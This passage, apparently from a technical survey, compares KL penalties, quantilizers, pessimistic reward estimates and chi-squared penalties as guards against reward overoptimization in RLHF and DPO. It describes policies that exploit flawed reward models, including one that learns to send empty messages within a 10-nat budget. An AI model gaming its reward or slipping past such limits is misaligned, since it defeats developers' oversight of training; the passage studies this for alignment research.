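reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ·log d)

The constants α and γ differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures the initial benefit of optimization, and γ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best distance, which is d = α/(2γ) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/γ − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller γ, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so a policy trained against a better reward model could usefully move further from the base model. The best distance for reinforcement learning is sensitive to γ. If α were three times γ, it would be about 55 nats, and reducing γ by a tenth would raise it to about 106.

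Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while going over the same ones four times made no difference. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the gold-model design, cautions that scaling up the reward model isn't always feasible.

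The best distance therefore depends on the evidence, at least in total. This is a good argument against using the same budget for every project, but a much weaker one against using a single budget within a project. Within a project, the developer can save checkpoints at several distances, ask people to compare their responses, and keep the best checkpoint. The developer needs some new judgments to do this, but doesn't have to estimate how reliable any particular label is.

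The experiment also couldn't have shown a benefit from tracking confidence in individual labels. The label always favored the response that the gold model scored higher, so labels never disagreed, and a near tie produced the same label as an overwhelming win. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the labels at random instead, but the results were noisier.

### Does the penalty do anything that stopping early doesn't?

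Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty in a separate set of runs, they found that it made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given distance, a penalized policy had the same gold reward as an unpenalized one but a higher proxy reward, so the penalty widened the gap between measured and actual quality.

This supports a budget more than a penalty, because the outcome depended on where the policy stopped. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limited each step throughout training, which slows the growth of the KL divergence, and they don't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

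Their results give less support for distance as a universal measure. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a budget tuned for one method doesn't transfer to the other. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

If the proxy's error were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly. For the gold reward to fall, the error must take another form, such as heavy-tailed noise. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the reward model's failure to responses unlike its training data. If they are right, what matters is the policy's distance from responses that annotators have judged, and distance from the reference model is a good substitute only while the policy still produces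 similar responses.

Collecting fresh feedback during training should then let the model move further from its base. To estimate the benefit, Gao and colleagues suppose that a developer divides a total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. If the fitted constants stay the same across stages and the distances are additive, the final gold reward increases by γ·d·log k. They didn't test this prediction, and it must fail eventually, because otherwise adding stages would raise the reward without limit.

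### Overoptimization in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They tested it alongside IPO and SLiC, two related methods that replace its logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people.

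As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rates improved and then declined. When β was small, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and got worse for the rest of it. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, whereas the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in √KL, fitted about as well as Gao's, so it is unclear which of the two better describes the curve.

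A developer can't find the peak by watching the usual training statistics. Among checkpoints of a given size, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking preference pairs indicated which ones wrote better summaries. Discouraging long answers didn't remove the problem either.

Rafailov and colleagues trace it to responses that don't appear in the data. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, and the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability. This is true of a policy that produces each half the time, but also of one that gives both the same tiny probability and almost always produces a third response that nobody has judged.

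This case is a problem for fixing DPO by recording confidence more accurately. A soft label of 0.5 sets a target log-ratio gap of zero between A and B, which both policies already have. A limit on KL divergence from the reference model, measured on the policy's own responses, would help, because always giving the third response produces a high divergence if the reference model rarely gives it. The β in the DPO loss is supposed to represent such a limit, but the loss is computed only on labelled pairs, and the theoretical link between β and the limit holds only if the data cover every response.

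Later work makes these experiments a weaker guide to current training. The RLHF Book describes recipes that add an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred response, so that its probability doesn't fall along with that of the rejected one. It also reports that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Several 2026 recipes for agents that use tools over many turns limit how far the policy drifts from the version that generated its latest training samples, and no longer penalize distance from the starting model. The results from 2022 and 2024 still show that a best distance can exist and that it changes with the quality of the reward, but they are too old, and come from models too small, for a developer to use them to find that distance today.

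### Bounding harm without measuring it

The theoretical argument for a limit is older than RLHF for language models. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for an agent she called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

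Suppose each action has a non-negative cost that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, ranked by utility, and rescales it, so no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it can't grow by more than 1/q either. If the trusted person causes an expected $5 of damage per decision, a 0.1-quantilizer causes an expected $50 at most. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly or how badly the utility function misjudges them. If the developer knows only the average cost under the trusted distribution, no other strategy with the same worst-case limit achieves a higher expected utility.

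Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A response can win only if it appears among the n samples, so its probability grows by a factor of at most n. A KL budget gives a weaker guarantee, because KL divergence averages over responses and a policy can use the entire budget to raise the probability of one of them. A q-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log(1/q) when the cutoff falls exactly between two actions. The table shows the highest probability that each kind of limit allows for a harmful response that the reference model gives one time in a million.

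| Fraction q | KL divergence | Highest probability under a quantilizer | Highest probability under a KL budget of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 1 in 500,000 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |

A policy reaches the figures in the last column only if the reward strongly favors the harmful response. But safety limits are meant for that situation, so the quantilizer's guarantee shouldn't be used to argue that a KL penalty is safe.

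Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization offers the best worst-case guarantee when the part of the goal missing from the reward can do unlimited damage but add only limited value. If the possible damage is limited and the possible value isn't, either pure imitation or pure maximization has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

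Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using rewards that could be exploited. In all three, they achieved more of what the designer wanted than reinforcement learning on the flawed reward did. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee.

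A quantilizer's limit also weakens over repeated decisions, as MIRI acknowledges. If an agent applies q = 0.1 separately to each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the limit once to the whole sequence avoids this, but then the agent must choose among complete plans. For a single response, a developer can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by sampling 100 candidates and picking one at random from the ten that score highest. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter described it as an open problem.

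### When the reference is only a prediction of someone trustworthy

All of these limits depend on starting from a distribution that is safe to stay near. A language model is at best a prediction of what trustworthy people would write, and Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to this prediction doesn't guarantee staying close to what those people would actually write.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, an imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the policy matches the imitator exactly. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

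Their main theorem shows that unprecedented events make this worse. For any hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some new event, then predicts that the person will pursue the highest possible reward. The data so far fit both equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second. If its prior favors simple hypotheses, halving the probability for each additional bit of description, and the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the second hypothesis is about a millionth as probable as the first. A policy that follows the second hypothesis after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues.

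More demonstrations by the trusted person barely help. Some simple events that could have served as the trigger occur during the demonstrations and are ruled out, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, as both the reference and a simulated student, and trained a policy to play the teacher. The policy was rewarded according to how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies, with an empty reply given a neutral score of 0.5. The policy had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens.

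The policy learned to send empty messages. The first few used up much of the budget, but once the pattern was established, the base model also assigned a high probability to more empty messages, so continuing used little more of the budget. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time. A 10-nat budget is enough to make certain something that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the base model, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would treat a student this way. They infer that the policy was further from real human writing than from the base model that imitates it.

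In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat policy was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat policy was silent more often. The average KL per token falls in these longer conversations, so a developer who watches only that average might conclude that the policy had become safer.

The reward was deliberately poor, and silence is not a catastrophic outcome. The experiment also does not test one step of the theory, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple to describe because they maximize reward. But it does show that a policy can abandon ordinary conversation within a budget of 10 nats, the same number Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful text.

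Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. The best policy would then shift probability only towards reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

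They would change the reference instead. Their proposed imitator considers every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the system asks for help. If one of these hypotheses describes the person correctly, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person.

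Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. The proposal uses the same budget in every situation, but how freely the policy can act within it depends on how much the imitator has learned. The policy can act where demonstrations are plentiful and consistent, because the plausible hypotheses agree there, but it has to stop and ask for help where demonstrations are scarce. A developer would therefore still have to estimate confidence, though in the demonstrations rather than in the reward.

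## The case for penalising uncertainty about the reward instead of distance

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose is more cautious where it has learned less about the trusted person. Advocates of pessimism want the same caution where less is known about the reward. A KL penalty can't provide it, because it penalises a given change equally regardless of how much feedback there is about it. If a policy raises a response's probability from 1% to 10%, the KL divergence grows by the same amount whether annotators have compared thousands of similar responses or none.

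Pessimistic methods lower the estimated reward where it is uncertain. The reduction is small for responses similar to those annotators have judged and large for unfamiliar ones, so training pushes the policy less towards unfamiliar responses. Most of these methods also keep a KL penalty, but they don't rely on it to guard against the reward model's mistakes.

### What an uncertain reward is worth

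In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) work out how large the reduction should be. They replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution over the rewards a response might deserve, then look for one number, the effective reward, to put back into the usual objective. Bayesian inference and robust optimization give different answers.

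The Bayesian answer extends the argument of Korbak and colleagues, in which an inspector accepts a response with probability exp(r/β). If nobody knows r exactly, the chance of acceptance is the average of exp(r/β) over its possible values. The effective reward is the fixed reward that would give the same chance:

r_Bayes = β log E[exp(r/β)].

For the robust answer, imagine an adversary who replaces the developer's distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays β for every nat by which Q diverges from p:

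r_robust = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p)}.

The algebra is the same as for the optimal policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary multiplies the probability of each possible reward by exp(−r/β), which favors the low ones, and the minimum is

r_robust = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If the reward has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(t·r) is exp(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t to 1/β and then to −1/β gives

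r_Bayes = μ + σ²/(2β)

r_robust = μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model gives responses A and B equally often. A's reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which is low because annotators have compared many responses like it. B's reward has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, which is higher because B is unusual.

| Reward used | A | B | Policy's share of A |
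|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Bayesian | 1.04 | 1.80 | 18% |
| Robust | 0.96 | −0.20 | 91% |

The Bayesian policy prefers B because so little is known about it. The exponential gives more weight to the chance that B is excellent than to the equal chance that it is terrible. Korbak suggested the opposite, that a policy should update only slightly on doubtful rewards. Hahami and colleagues concede that the inspector story is informal for normal distributions, since it would need acceptance probabilities above one. But bounded rewards don't remove the preference for uncertainty, because by Jensen's inequality r_Bayes is at least as large as the mean for any distribution, so a developer who wants caution has to add it as a separate assumption.

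The same thing happens with votes. Suppose that, in the earlier case of 6 votes out of 10 for A with a Beta(10,10) prior, B's reward is known and only A's is uncertain. At β = 1, using the average estimate of the share, the model produces A 53.3% of the time. The Bayesian average raises this to 55.2%, and the robust average lowers it to 51.7%. After 600 votes out of 1,000 for A, all three methods give 59.8% or 59.9%.

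Pessimism, unlike proportional updating, moves the policy even without evidence. When there are no votes, the robust rule shifts the policy away from unfamiliar responses, while the Beta rule leaves it where it was. If A and B in the table had the same mean, the robust policy would still give A 87% of the time, although nothing suggests that A is better. This is a drawback when the unfamiliar responses are good.

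### Asking several reward models

A standard reward model gives one score with no indication of how uncertain it is. A common remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The members tend to agree on responses like those in the training data and disagree on others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tried combining the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. They found that the last two rules, which are more cautious, reduced overoptimization.

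Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases of r_robust. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, so the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score. In between, if the scores are normally distributed, the effective reward is the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is 1/(2β). Coste and colleagues left λ for the developer to tune.

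To see where the variance rule fails, suppose eight members of a ten-model ensemble score a response at 1 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the sample variance is about 0.71.

| β | Exact robust reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest score from any ensemble member, which the members' scores cannot justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is enough to estimate little more than a distribution's mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is imprecise, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

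Training several reward models also takes a lot of compute. In *Bayesian reward models for LLM alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty from a single network by approximating the range of weights supported by the preference data. Using these estimates reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

### Coverage, and a stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues get pessimism without estimating uncertainty at all. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses that annotators compared. A response that the reference model rarely gives is then one that annotators have rarely judged. To measure how far a policy depends on such responses, they use the coverage coefficient

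C = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

averaged over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 when the two models agree. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, and the logarithm is what makes it too weak.

Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it overrates one response by 10, and the reference model gives that response one time in a million. On the reference model's own output, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. A policy that gives the response 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 1.1 nats from the reference model, but the reward model overrates the policy's output by 1 on average. The coverage coefficient, C, is about 10,000, which better reflects the danger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's responses is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's. Here that limit is about 100 × 0.01 = 1, which matches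 the actual average error.

Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which in their definition is (C − 1)/2. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. If z is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, DPO treats β log z as the response's reward, up to a constant. χPO uses β(z + log z) instead. The z term comes from the χ² penalty and the log z term from a KL penalty. They keep the KL penalty because a χ² penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula linking policy and reward no longer holds.

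DPO and χPO behave similarly for responses that become less likely. But multiplying a response's probability by 100 takes an extra reward of 4.6β under DPO and about 104β under χPO. If the reference model gives a response one time in 10,000, and its estimated reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative, then at β = 0.1 DPO's optimal policy gives that response 69% of the time, while χPO's gives it 0.09% of the time. χPO therefore limits the damage if the estimate is wrong, but it almost always misses a much better answer if the estimate is right.

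Their main theorem says how β should depend on the amount of data. With n comparisons, and leaving out factors for the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies, the χPO policy's true expected reward falls short of any rival policy's by at most about

√(C/n) + β·C + 1/(β·n),

where C is the rival's coverage coefficient. The middle term is the cost of caution, which grows with β, and the last is the cost of overoptimization, which shrinks. Making β proportional to 1/√n balances them, so a developer with 100 times as many comparisons should use a β one-tenth as large. This is a formal argument for letting the policy move further when feedback is plentiful, and it uses one β for the whole dataset. It fixes only how β should scale, though. The omitted factors grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and the ideal β also depends on the rival's coverage, which nobody knows in advance.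 The theorem also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. For preferences that needn't fit any reward, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind.

The paper illustrates the difference with four possible responses and a reward model trained on n comparisons. A safe response, with a reward of 0.5, makes up half of the reference model's output. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), and one has a reward of 1 while the other has a reward of 0. A worthless response makes up the rest. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons, and then the reward model can only guess which of the two is the good one.

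Suppose n = 1,000 and it guesses wrong. At β = 0.072, DPO's policy gives the bad rare response as often as the safe one. χPO with β = 1/√n, or 0.032, gives the bad one 0.8% of the time and the safe one 99.2%. A well-chosen β would have helped DPO considerably in this example, since at β = 0.14 it gives the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to make DPO fail at every β.

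Their experiment shows a similar pattern. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

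At the standard setting of one pass with β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that bad settings degrade its performance less. Some of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because at the same β the χPO policy also stays much closer to the reference model in KL divergence. The experiment doesn't show that χPO beats a carefully tuned DPO run stopped in time.

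### When rare errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give another reason to doubt KL divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed across the reference model's responses, meaning that the probability of it exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Then a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

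Suppose that, under the reference model, the probability of an error above t in the measured reward is 1/t³. A policy could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% and otherwise copy the reference model. Its average measured reward would rise by about 10 or more, and its KL divergence from the reference model would be 0.15 nats. If it instead produced errors above a million one time in 100,000, it would get the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Such a policy hardly differs from the reference model, so its true value hardly improves. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), either policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

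In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, the coverage coefficient is about 100,000 for the first version and 100 million for the second, so a χ² penalty would rule out what a KL penalty allows.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed error. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. A search for adversarial text also found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the search's best sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, while its KL divergence from the base model would be 13 nats. A developer can also rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward.

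The assumption of independence is the weak point, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. One participant in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post from which the paper grew, objected that a proxy usually fails in particular situations. For example, smiling faces are a sign of happy people, but not if someone fills the world with artificial faces. Another comment gives a counterexample in which errors are normally distributed for responses of ordinary value and zero for responses of extreme value. Selecting for ever higher measured reward then mostly finds ordinary responses with large errors. The outcome is much worse than it would be under independence, even though the reward model is more accurate on the best responses.

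Other readers thought "catastrophic" was too strong a word for a policy that ends up no better than the reference model. The theorems don't cover rewards that lead a policy to do active harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, avoid the independence assumption by requiring only that the proxy and the true reward have some correlation r on the reference policy's behavior. They propose a χ² penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the policy with the highest return under the worst-case reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their solution also includes a χ² penalty, weighted by √(1 − r²)/r. The weight is 0.48 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.73 for a correlation of 0.5, so a less reliable proxy keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Their policies had better worst-case returns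 than Laidlaw's method in five simulated environments. A developer still has to guess r, because measuring it would require the true reward.

A limit this strict also prevents a policy from becoming far more likely than its reference model to achieve any given outcome. According to the discussion of the forum post, this probably makes χ² penalties useful only when the reference model is already capable.

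### What a KL penalty is good for

Other theoretical work is more favourable to KL divergence. Coming within ε of the best possible reward ordinarily takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that when the objective includes a KL penalty, the number can grow only as 1/ε once ε is small. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.01 would take 100 samples instead of 10,000.

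The improvement comes from the shape of the penalised objective. A policy's shortfall on this objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. When the error in the estimated reward is small, the shortfall grows with the square of that error. With n samples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The 2024 result required a reference model that covers every response well. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires good coverage only of the optimal policy's responses, but it relies on pessimism to weaken the requirement. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL penalty prevents the optimal policy from changing any response's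 probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This keeps the policy near responses the reference model gives, and Wu and colleagues show that the plain reward estimate is then good enough. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/ε rate to a KL penalty with the two models swapped.

These theorems measure the shortfall on the reward minus the KL penalty, whereas Huang and colleagues measure it on the reward alone, so the results don't contradict each other. If β is chosen badly, a policy can come very close to the best penalised score and still be poor. Wu and colleagues' bound for a policy that learns from new feedback as it goes also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is harmless only when β is large. At β = 0.05 it is 485 million. KL divergence isn't the best choice available even on the measure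 that favours it, because the 2025 paper on f-divergences finds that a class of stronger penalties, which includes χ² divergence, achieves the 1/ε rate without pessimism or any condition on coverage.

### Ignoring updates that the reward model can't support

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to individual training updates. It starts from Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An error in the reward model does the most damage when it reverses the advantage's sign.

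Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change for the sign to flip. A reward model typically turns a response into a list of numbers, its features, and multiplies them by a list of weights to get the score. The smallest change in those weights that flips the sign of response j is

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖,

where A_j is the advantage, h_j the response's features and h̄ the group's average features. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is a cutoff for how much error to allow for. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, and their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. Then Δ is 0.25 for the ordinary response and 0.05 for the odd one. With ε at 0.1, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training reinforces the ordinary response at reduced strength and makes the odd one less likely, even though the reward model scored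 it above average.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" model replaced human judges. The table shows how often it rated a policy's responses above reference answers. The ensemble has three reward models and uses the variance rule.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
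| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it lost clearly to BSPO, which keeps the policy to responses the original model might plausibly give and won 78.3% of the time. The ensemble did worse than plain Dr.GRPO on all four summarization tasks. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, but three full-sized members did no better on Pythia 1B, at 5.9%. This is hard to reconcile with Coste and colleagues' success with ensembles, and it suggests that the variance rule's performance depends heavily on the setting.

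For Pythia 1B, raising β kept the Dr.GRPO policy closer to its starting point but never brought its gold reward up to SignCert-PO's. Ono and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.2, and the 21.0% in the table comes from the best of them, 0.01. SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty, though, since the gold reward collapsed with both methods at β = 0.001.

The gap of 60.0% against 21.0% in the table exaggerates the benefit. Dr.GRPO won 55.8% of the time at its best point during training, so most of the gap comes from training it for too long. A developer who noticed the peak could have stopped there. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses brought Dr.GRPO to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO as well brought it to 62.3%. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method using the gold model's verdicts on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model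 couldn't do.

It's also doubtful how much of the gain comes from caution about unfamiliar responses. Ono and colleagues found that the responses with the lowest multipliers mostly had an advantage near zero, and that the distance between features mattered much less. A version that ignored the features and used only the size of the advantage still won 54.3% of the time. So SignCert-PO works largely by giving less weight to responses with an advantage near zero. Its benefit was largest when the reward model had the least preference data, as a pessimist would expect. The method added almost nothing to the training time.

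### The uncertainty has to be right

Pessimism protects a policy only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong. An ensemble misses any error that all its members share. If an ensemble's estimate is half the true standard deviation, the deduction σ²/(2β) is a quarter of what it should be. Coste and colleagues could compensate for this by tuning λ, but a developer who follows the formula can't.

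Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training labels, which record only which response won, make the reward model's confidence less reliable. They recommend labels that also record how confident the annotator was, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

χPO avoids the problem by using the reference model's probabilities in place of an uncertainty estimate, but this works only if the reference model wrote the responses that annotators compared. A developer who trains on a public dataset of other models' responses loses that connection. The reference model may often give an answer that no annotator has seen, and χPO would treat it as well tested.

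SignCert-PO measures how hard the reward model's verdict is to change, not whether it is correct. Ono and colleagues did find that the reward model agreed with the gold model more often on responses with a large Δ. But a response also gets a large Δ when the verdict is wrong and hard to change, and training then reinforces the mistake at nearly full strength. Even with SignCert-PO, the reward model and the gold model agreed on which of two responses was better only about 60% of the time on the summarization task, where guessing would give 50%.

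## The case for a loose anchor when answers can be checked

A reward model is reliable only near the responses that annotators have judged, but an automatic check works equally well on unfamiliar responses. If its results are correct, a policy can move far from its reference model and still receive an accurate reward. Many developers who train on verifiable rewards have concluded that they need little or no KL penalty.

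### Recipes that set β to zero

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, is the usual precedent. It builds on GRPO, the method that Dr. GRPO modifies, but leaves out the KL term. It still limits individual updates. Once a token's probability has risen by 28% since the policy generated the samples, raising it further does not improve the training objective. Because this limit is measured from a recent version of the policy, it slows the policy's movement without limiting how far it eventually gets from the base model.

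*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, gives two reasons for removing the penalty. The policy diverges substantially under GRPO anyway, and keeping a copy of the reference model uses compute. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, repeats both reasons and adds that recent studies had found the penalty unnecessary for stable training. *LORE* (2025), which describes a search-relevance model, argues that supervised fine-tuning has already fixed the model's format and style of reasoning, and that a penalty after that stage mainly keeps it from finding better reasoning.

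For *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI tried β values from 0.03 to 0.1 in training on verifiable rewards and chose 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 13-billion one. For its next generation of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), it dropped the KL term to allow freer updates and reported that this caused neither overoptimization nor instability. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (May 2026) uses β = 0 as its main setting for rule-based rewards.

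Magistral's first reason is weak. If a policy diverges despite a penalty, the penalty may be too small. Divergence isn't inevitable even without a penalty, since the *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) measured a KL divergence below 0.3 after 150 unpenalised steps. The penalty may also have been faulty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that software estimates the KL divergence from samples, and that an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. If a developer puts the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) directly into the loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds only noise. GRPO uses a different estimate, whose gradient at each token is that of a KL divergence with the two models swapped.

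Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems, this version performed better on both math and unrelated tasks. Some of the evidence that KL penalties are useless may therefore come from penalties that didn't implement the stated objective.

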